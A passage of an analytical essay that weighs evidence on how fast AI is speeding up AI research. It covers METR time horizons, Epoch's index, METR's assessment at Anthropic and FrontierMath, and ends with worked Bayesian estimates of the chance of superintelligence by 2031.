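METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted early sign. METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

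Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between the first two models and about every three and a half months between the last two. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

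METR had already expanded its collection in January, but this only raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. So the measure became unreliable just as the results became most interesting. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR can't check that forecast with a test limited to 16 hours.

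Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of jobs that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that current models can handle them. But at a 50 percent success rate, a project that needed five such jobs in a row would succeed only about 3 percent of the time if nobody caught the failures. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 percent success, which is always much shorter. Even at that rate, all five jobs would succeed only about a third of the time.

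Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were given different tests. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 to 15 points a year, so released models have improved quickly, but there is little sign that progress has sped up recently.

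Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unfamiliar programming tasks, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, possibly because developers hadn't concentrated on training models for those conditions. If that is the reason, we can't assume that a rise in a capability index means an equal rise in ability at something developers rarely train for, such as choosing drug targets. Nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get on such an index, either.

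### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring what *AI 2027* says should happen first. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", with people still supervising. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, treats this rise as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own progress.

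Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The ratings also measure Claude's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends Anthropic's trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, but almost all of that trend's rise so far happened within six months.

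OpenAI's figures are mixed. Patel notes that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that OpenAI values the agents, but spending could rise even if much of it were wasted. Help Net Security reported in September that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

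Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, concludes from OpenAI's data that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he also estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, if each improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large, all the improvements together add up to only 1.25 times the first, and the process dies out. For it to keep going, the loop would have to be at least five times stronger, so that each improvement led to another at least as large.

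Naam expects diminishing returns, with each advance requiring more money and computing power than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake. He argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR reported an acceleration two months later.

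Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. This suggests that AI could do the technical work before it could judge what made a good paper. But two papers are a very small sample. Even if 40 percent of such AI papers were good enough, both would still fail 36 percent of the time.

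### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined Anthropic's data on computing power, staffing and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try those models.

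Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

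METR then tried to work out what had caused the acceleration. Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

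The effect on research itself may be larger than a doubling. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in computing power and half from better methods and data. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, progress from methods and data has to triple in speed for the overall pace to double.

The measurement is less precise than the confidence interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR also acknowledges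 that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. A slow start would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, the way its questions were framed, and METR's own research on how badly people answer such questions. Even an accurate answer wouldn't measure research progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more of them. But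 a quick experiment can still wait for computing power or produce nothing useful.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this by saying the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible, but the removals leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgment.

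An early sign inside a company may also reach the public late. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

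Despite these limits, METR's result should raise our estimate of the chance of near-term superintelligence, because many informed people had expected less. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup from AI of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reports a survey in which experts gave a median chance of 20 percent to a threefold acceleration by 2029, and forecasters with excellent records gave it 8 percent. That survey measured progress differently, but a doubling by late 2026 makes a tripling by 2029 look more likely than it did.

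Progress could be slow even if AI doubles the speed of research. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a slow scenario in which AI doubles the speed of researchers' work but has no earth-shaking effect by 2035, because it remains poor at tasks without clear answers. To tell this scenario from a faster one, we would need to know whether the acceleration continues. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

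### Whether FrontierMath gave a warning

Most of these signs are hard to judge because nobody knows yet what they will lead to. FrontierMath is easier to judge because the mathematical breakthroughs it might have predicted have since happened. It is a set of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and the problems in its hardest group, Tier 4, are meant to resemble short research projects. The best Tier 4 score was about 5 percent in July 2025, 48 percent in May 2026 and 97.6 percent in September 2026.

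The benchmark provided a useful warning in May 2026, about four months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. But it would probably have led people to expect slower progress than occurred, because a straight line through the first two scores predicts only about 65 percent in September. Part of the gap between that prediction and the actual score may come from the test itself. Epoch corrected many faulty problems in June, and wrong reference answers in the old version could have lowered the earlier scores.

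The warning was much less clear in 2025, when the speed at which scores were rising was a better guide than their level. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that year in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath as a whole had risen from about 10 to about 25 percent since January. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* had named superhuman scores on FrontierMath as one possible sign of fast progress in 2025. Someone who treated this as a strict test would have marked it as failed at the end of the year and pushed back their forecast for human-level AI, less than nine months before the Navier–Stokes result.

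Nobody knew which score would correspond to which achievement, either. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture in a month when the best Tier 4 score was still below 50%. By September the leading model could answer nearly every Tier 4 problem, so we can't use the test to anticipate further progress. The nearest equivalent for medicine might be a test of whether AI can predict the results of unpublished drug trials, which could show improvement years before a new drug reached patients.

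### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel asked in 2023 why AI hadn't made discoveries, and in 2025 he dismissed slow adoption as an excuse for AI's small economic effects. He now thinks mathematics shows how suddenly AI could become good at AI research. In both fields, he argues, people can define a clear problem and check the answer, so a model can practise thousands of times. For example, researchers can test a new training method by measuring how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen.

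Patel thinks AI research suits current systems better than mathematics does. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Mathematicians care about those abilities because they want to understand their subject, but AI companies mostly want methods that work. Patel believes many such methods are waiting for somebody persistent enough to combine existing ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did in 2017.

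This example has the same weakness as Amodei's story about CRISPR, because researchers in 2015 couldn't know which ideas were worth combining. AI could try far more combinations than people can, so the weakness is less serious if each attempt takes few resources.

If Patel is right, a cure is a particularly poor early sign. He calls even GPT-6 narrow, because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects such narrow systems to become excellent at AI research and then build successors that are good at everything. In that case, AI could remain unimpressive in medicine until very shortly before superintelligence.

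Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is in turning a vague goal such as general intelligence into a measure that a system can't game, and that improving the score afterward is the easy part. Patel replied by suggesting several measures, including how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to work on many kinds of problems. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, for example, and it later proved good at generating text and images.

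That history is encouraging for his view, but checking an AI experiment can take much more time and computing power than checking a proof. A training method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can take weeks. AI therefore can't try thousands of training methods at full scale as easily as it can try thousands of proofs.

Another objection is that data is missing for most other kinds of work too, as Geoffrey Miller argued for medicine. An automated researcher couldn't easily invent that data, because it couldn't check whether the examples were realistic. Patel answers with a study he funded, in which Princeton student Jerry Han compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial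 examples, which didn't require expertise in other subjects.

This is a good answer for abilities that models can learn from text, but it is less convincing for medicine, for the reasons Miller gives. Even if Patel is right that AI will soon transform AI research, the resulting systems might still need years of new biological data before they could cure cancer.

Some of Patel's proposed measures also wouldn't settle his disagreement with people who expect slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Success at games would therefore be little reason to prefer Patel's view to Erdil's. It would be more informative if METR repeated its investigation and found Anthropic improving its models at four times the old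 pace, because that result is much less likely if Naam is right that the feedback loop is weak than if Patel is right.

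## Putting numbers on the update

Using Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, and people disagree about that far more than they could disagree about how much the missing cure counts as evidence. Their forecasts are also hard to compare, because they describe different milestones and few are about superintelligence.

### The range of starting beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that can outperform a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost.

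The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that they would agree by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Superintelligence is a harder milestone and 2031 is an earlier date, so these experts would presumably put the chance of superintelligence by 2031 much lower than 20 percent.

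The experts may be too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts put two similar questions to 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116, according to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*. The dates are now mainly of historical interest.

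Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about superintelligence in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 5.9 percent thought it already existed, 20.6 percent expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7 percent thought it could take more than 25. The survey was small, but it shows how widely people who publish in the field disagree.

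The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts a lot within a year. In January 2026 it expected superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. By April, the project reported, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR published its investigation of Anthropic in November. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The project's forecasters now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

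Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who had long argued for gradual progress, also sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. Both forecasts are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If someone puts the chance of superintelligence by 2031 at 60 percent without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2031 at 25 percent, their overall estimate should be 45 percent.

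80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that all five have shortened their estimates in recent years. It considers none of the forecasts especially reliable.

Forecasts of medical progress are scarcer and harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute described a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, including breakthroughs in cancer treatment, and asked its expert panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose it as the closest match to reality. AIgazine reports their answer, 23 percent, as the odds of the scenario. But every panelist could answer 23 percent while being certain that most of the panel would choose something else. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that it revised its report after critics pointed out the problem. The scenario also includes progress in other fields, so the forecast doesn't give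 a probability for cancer alone.

Forecasts from late 2026 already reflect that year's evidence, so the calculations below start from what someone might have believed at the beginning of 2025.

### A worked example

In early 2025, someone might have put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 at 30 percent. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The prior odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.429.

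The first piece of evidence is that AI had cured no cancer by December 2026. Suppose the chance of this was 0.97 if superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2031, and 0.995 if it won't. Then:

likelihood ratio = 0.97 / 0.995 = 0.975

posterior odds = 0.429 × 0.975 = 0.418

posterior probability = 0.418 / 1.418 = 29.5 percent

Both likelihoods are close to 1 because a new drug designed by a 2024 model would have had to move at the pace of the COVID-19 vaccines to reach pharmacies by then. The 3 percent chance of a cure in the first case is for a shortcut, such as an old drug that turns out to cure a tumour. The chance is only 0.5 percent in the second case because weaker AI would be less likely to find one. The result doesn't depend much on these guesses. If the chance of a cure in the first case were 10 percent instead of 3, the answer would still be about 28 percent.

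Persistent software faults count for more. Suppose the chance that AI companies' products would still have ordinary bugs was 0.6 if superintelligence is near and 0.9 if it isn't. Applied alone to the original 30 percent:

likelihood ratio = 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667

posterior odds = 0.429 × 0.667 = 0.286

posterior probability = 0.286 / 1.286 = 22 percent

The likelihoods are further apart because software needs no clinical trials, and Anthropic spent months trying to remove the flicker from Claude Code. But 0.6 is still more than half, because AI has up to five more years to improve and companies often put new features first. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that AI had made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that the Automated Coder would require a speed-up of about 20 times. So even somebody who expected superintelligence very soon had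 no reason to expect flawless software that year, which is another reason not to go below 0.6. The 0.9 is not higher because AI could remove most ordinary bugs while remaining far from superintelligence.

The year's mathematical results point the other way. Suppose their chance was 0.5 if superintelligence is near and 0.2 if it isn't:

likelihood ratio = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

posterior odds = 0.429 × 2.5 = 1.071

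posterior probability = 1.071 / 2.071 = 52 percent

Proving the Riemann hypothesis required the kind of hard intellectual work that a superintelligence must be able to do, so the first likelihood is higher. It is only 0.5 because the proofs could easily have come a year or two later even if superintelligence is near. The second is as high as 0.2 because proofs are easy to check, so AI can succeed through trial and error without being good at much else.

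Experts in 2025 would probably have called both likelihoods, 0.5 and 0.2, too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 of them that August and September. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the chance was the same every year, that implies only about a 7 percent chance by December 2026. With a 30 percent prior, the likelihoods used here imply 29 percent. Dividing both by four would bring that down to about 7 percent, but their ratio would still be 2.5 and the probability of near-term superintelligence would still rise to 52 percent. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the results were if superintelligence is near than if it isn't, and the survey didn't ask about that.

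If the three pieces of evidence are independent, we can multiply all the ratios:

posterior odds = 0.429 × 0.975 × 0.667 × 2.5 = about 0.70

posterior probability = 0.70 / 1.70 = 41 percent

Leaving out the missing cure altogether would change the result by less than one percentage point.

### A sceptic and a believer

Other people could reasonably choose different numbers. The table compares an invented sceptic, who began 2025 at 10 percent, with an invented believer, who began at 60 percent. In each pair of likelihoods, the first assumes superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2031 and the second assumes it won't.

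| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 60% |
| No cancer cure | 0.95 and 0.995 | 0.99 and 0.995 |
| Persistent software faults | 0.4 and 0.95 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Major mathematical results | 0.5 and 0.35 | 0.6 and 0.15 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 0.57 | 3.54 |
| Posterior | 6% | 84% |

The sceptic thinks AI within five years of superintelligence should already cope with ordinary, messy work, and so gives persistent faults only a 0.4 chance if superintelligence is that close. Ramez Naam's data are a reason to take such work seriously. He reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than influential forecasts predicted, and that the gap is growing. Redwood Research also found that AI did worse on AI companies' internal tasks than on METR's, but only by a factor of two or three, and didn't see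 that gap growing rapidly. The believer expects such unevenness until AI has taken over AI research, and so isn't much surprised by persistent faults.

They also disagree about mathematics. The sceptic thinks that because proofs are easy to check, even AI with narrow abilities would probably have produced great ones eventually. The believer replies that hardly anyone expected such proofs by 2026.

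The same evidence has moved the sceptic and the believer further apart, but very little of their disagreement is about cancer. If the sceptic adopted the believer's likelihoods for the missing cure and changed nothing else, the sceptic's answer would rise only from 6.0 to 6.2 percent. The same change for software would raise it to 12 percent, and for mathematics to 15 percent. Adopting only the believer's prior would raise it to 46 percent.

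Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the prior. The most important likelihood is the chance of the mathematical results if superintelligence isn't near, which the sceptic puts at 0.35 and the believer at 0.15. If the sceptic adopted the believer's figure and changed nothing else, the sceptic's answer would rise to 13 percent.

Real forecasters disagree about similar things. Patel hosted a discussion in late November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance of an "intelligence explosion" in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Erdil said they differed mainly in how strongly they believed that AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Patel is now closer to the believer, though earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence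 was "at least the better part of a decade" away.

### Why the evidence overlaps

The 41 percent in the first example is right only if the proofs are evidence about software faults solely because they are evidence about superintelligence. But the proofs and the faults may have the same cause. Redwood Research explains that AI can do very large, easily checked programming jobs because it can write a set of tests and then spend a huge amount of time improving its work against them. AI that works this way should be good at finding formal proofs but also leave faults that its tests don't cover.

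To allow for this, we can update on the missing cure and the proofs first, which gives odds of 1.045, or 51 percent. We then estimate how likely persistent faults were, given that AI had produced the proofs. If superintelligence isn't near, the proofs probably came from AI that is good mainly at tasks with a reliable checker. That makes persistent faults more likely, so we might raise their probability in that case from 0.9 to 0.95.

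How to adjust the 0.6 is less clear. If superintelligence is near, great proofs might be a sign of broad ability, which would make bugs less likely. Lowering 0.6 to 0.5 gives a final answer of about 35 percent. But AI might also stay uneven until shortly before superintelligence, as Patel expects. The proofs would then make bugs more likely even if superintelligence is near, and raising 0.6 to 0.7 gives about 43 percent. The overlap can therefore move the result in either direction, though both answers are above the original 30 percent.

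The lack of a cure overlaps less with the other evidence, because trials and laboratory work would have delayed nearly any cure past December 2026, whether or not AI was good at mathematics or software.

### If there is still no cure in 2030 or 2035

The lack of a cure will become stronger evidence as drugs from better AI systems have time to finish their trials. For each approval date, the table shows the latest that a drug could have been designed and still be approved by then, based on the schedules for the molecule designed in March 2024.

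| Approved by | Typical pace | Fast laboratory work and accelerated approval | Fast laboratory work and imatinib's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | January 2017 | November 2019 | July 2022 |
| December 2030 | January 2021 | November 2023 | July 2026 |
| December 2035 | January 2026 | November 2028 | July 2031 |

By December 2030, a drug designed in 2024 would not have had time to reach approval, even by the accelerated route. By December 2035, drugs designed with the models of 2024 and 2025 would have had time to reach approval at the typical pace, and some designed in 2028 could have been approved by the accelerated route.

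By 2035 people should also know whether superintelligence arrived by the end of 2031. So suppose that on each date somebody instead asks whether it will arrive in the following five years, again starting from a probability of 30 percent.

We can start estimating the likelihoods from the share of cancer drugs that get from Phase 1 to approval, which is 4.7 percent. Suppose that one approved drug in ten cures most of the patients who take it. Each drug that enters trials then has a 0.47 percent chance of becoming an approved cure. Suppose also that AI close to superintelligence would triple that chance to 1.41 percent, and that weaker AI wouldn't change it. These assumptions are invented, but they show what the answer depends on.

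With 10 AI-designed cancer drugs through trials by December 2030, the chance of no cure would be 0.9859^10, or 0.87, if superintelligence were near, and 0.9953^10, or 0.95, if it weren't. The absence of a cure would then lower the probability of near-term superintelligence from 30 percent to about 28 percent. With 35 drugs by December 2035, the chances of no cure would be 0.61 and 0.85, and the probability would fall from 30 percent to about 24 percent. The missing cure would then count almost as heavily as software faults did in the first example.

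The number of drugs matters more than the date. Jayatunga and colleagues' loose count already included about 35 cancer compounds that had entered trials by the end of 2023, so 35 by 2035 may be far too low. If 200 had been through trials without producing a cure, the 30 percent would fall to about 6 percent.

Anyone who agrees with Kevin Kelly or Geoffrey Miller that medicine mainly lacks experiments and data should expect less than a threefold improvement from better AI. If AI close to superintelligence were no better than weaker AI at choosing cancer drugs, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and even 200 failures would not be evidence about whether superintelligence was near.
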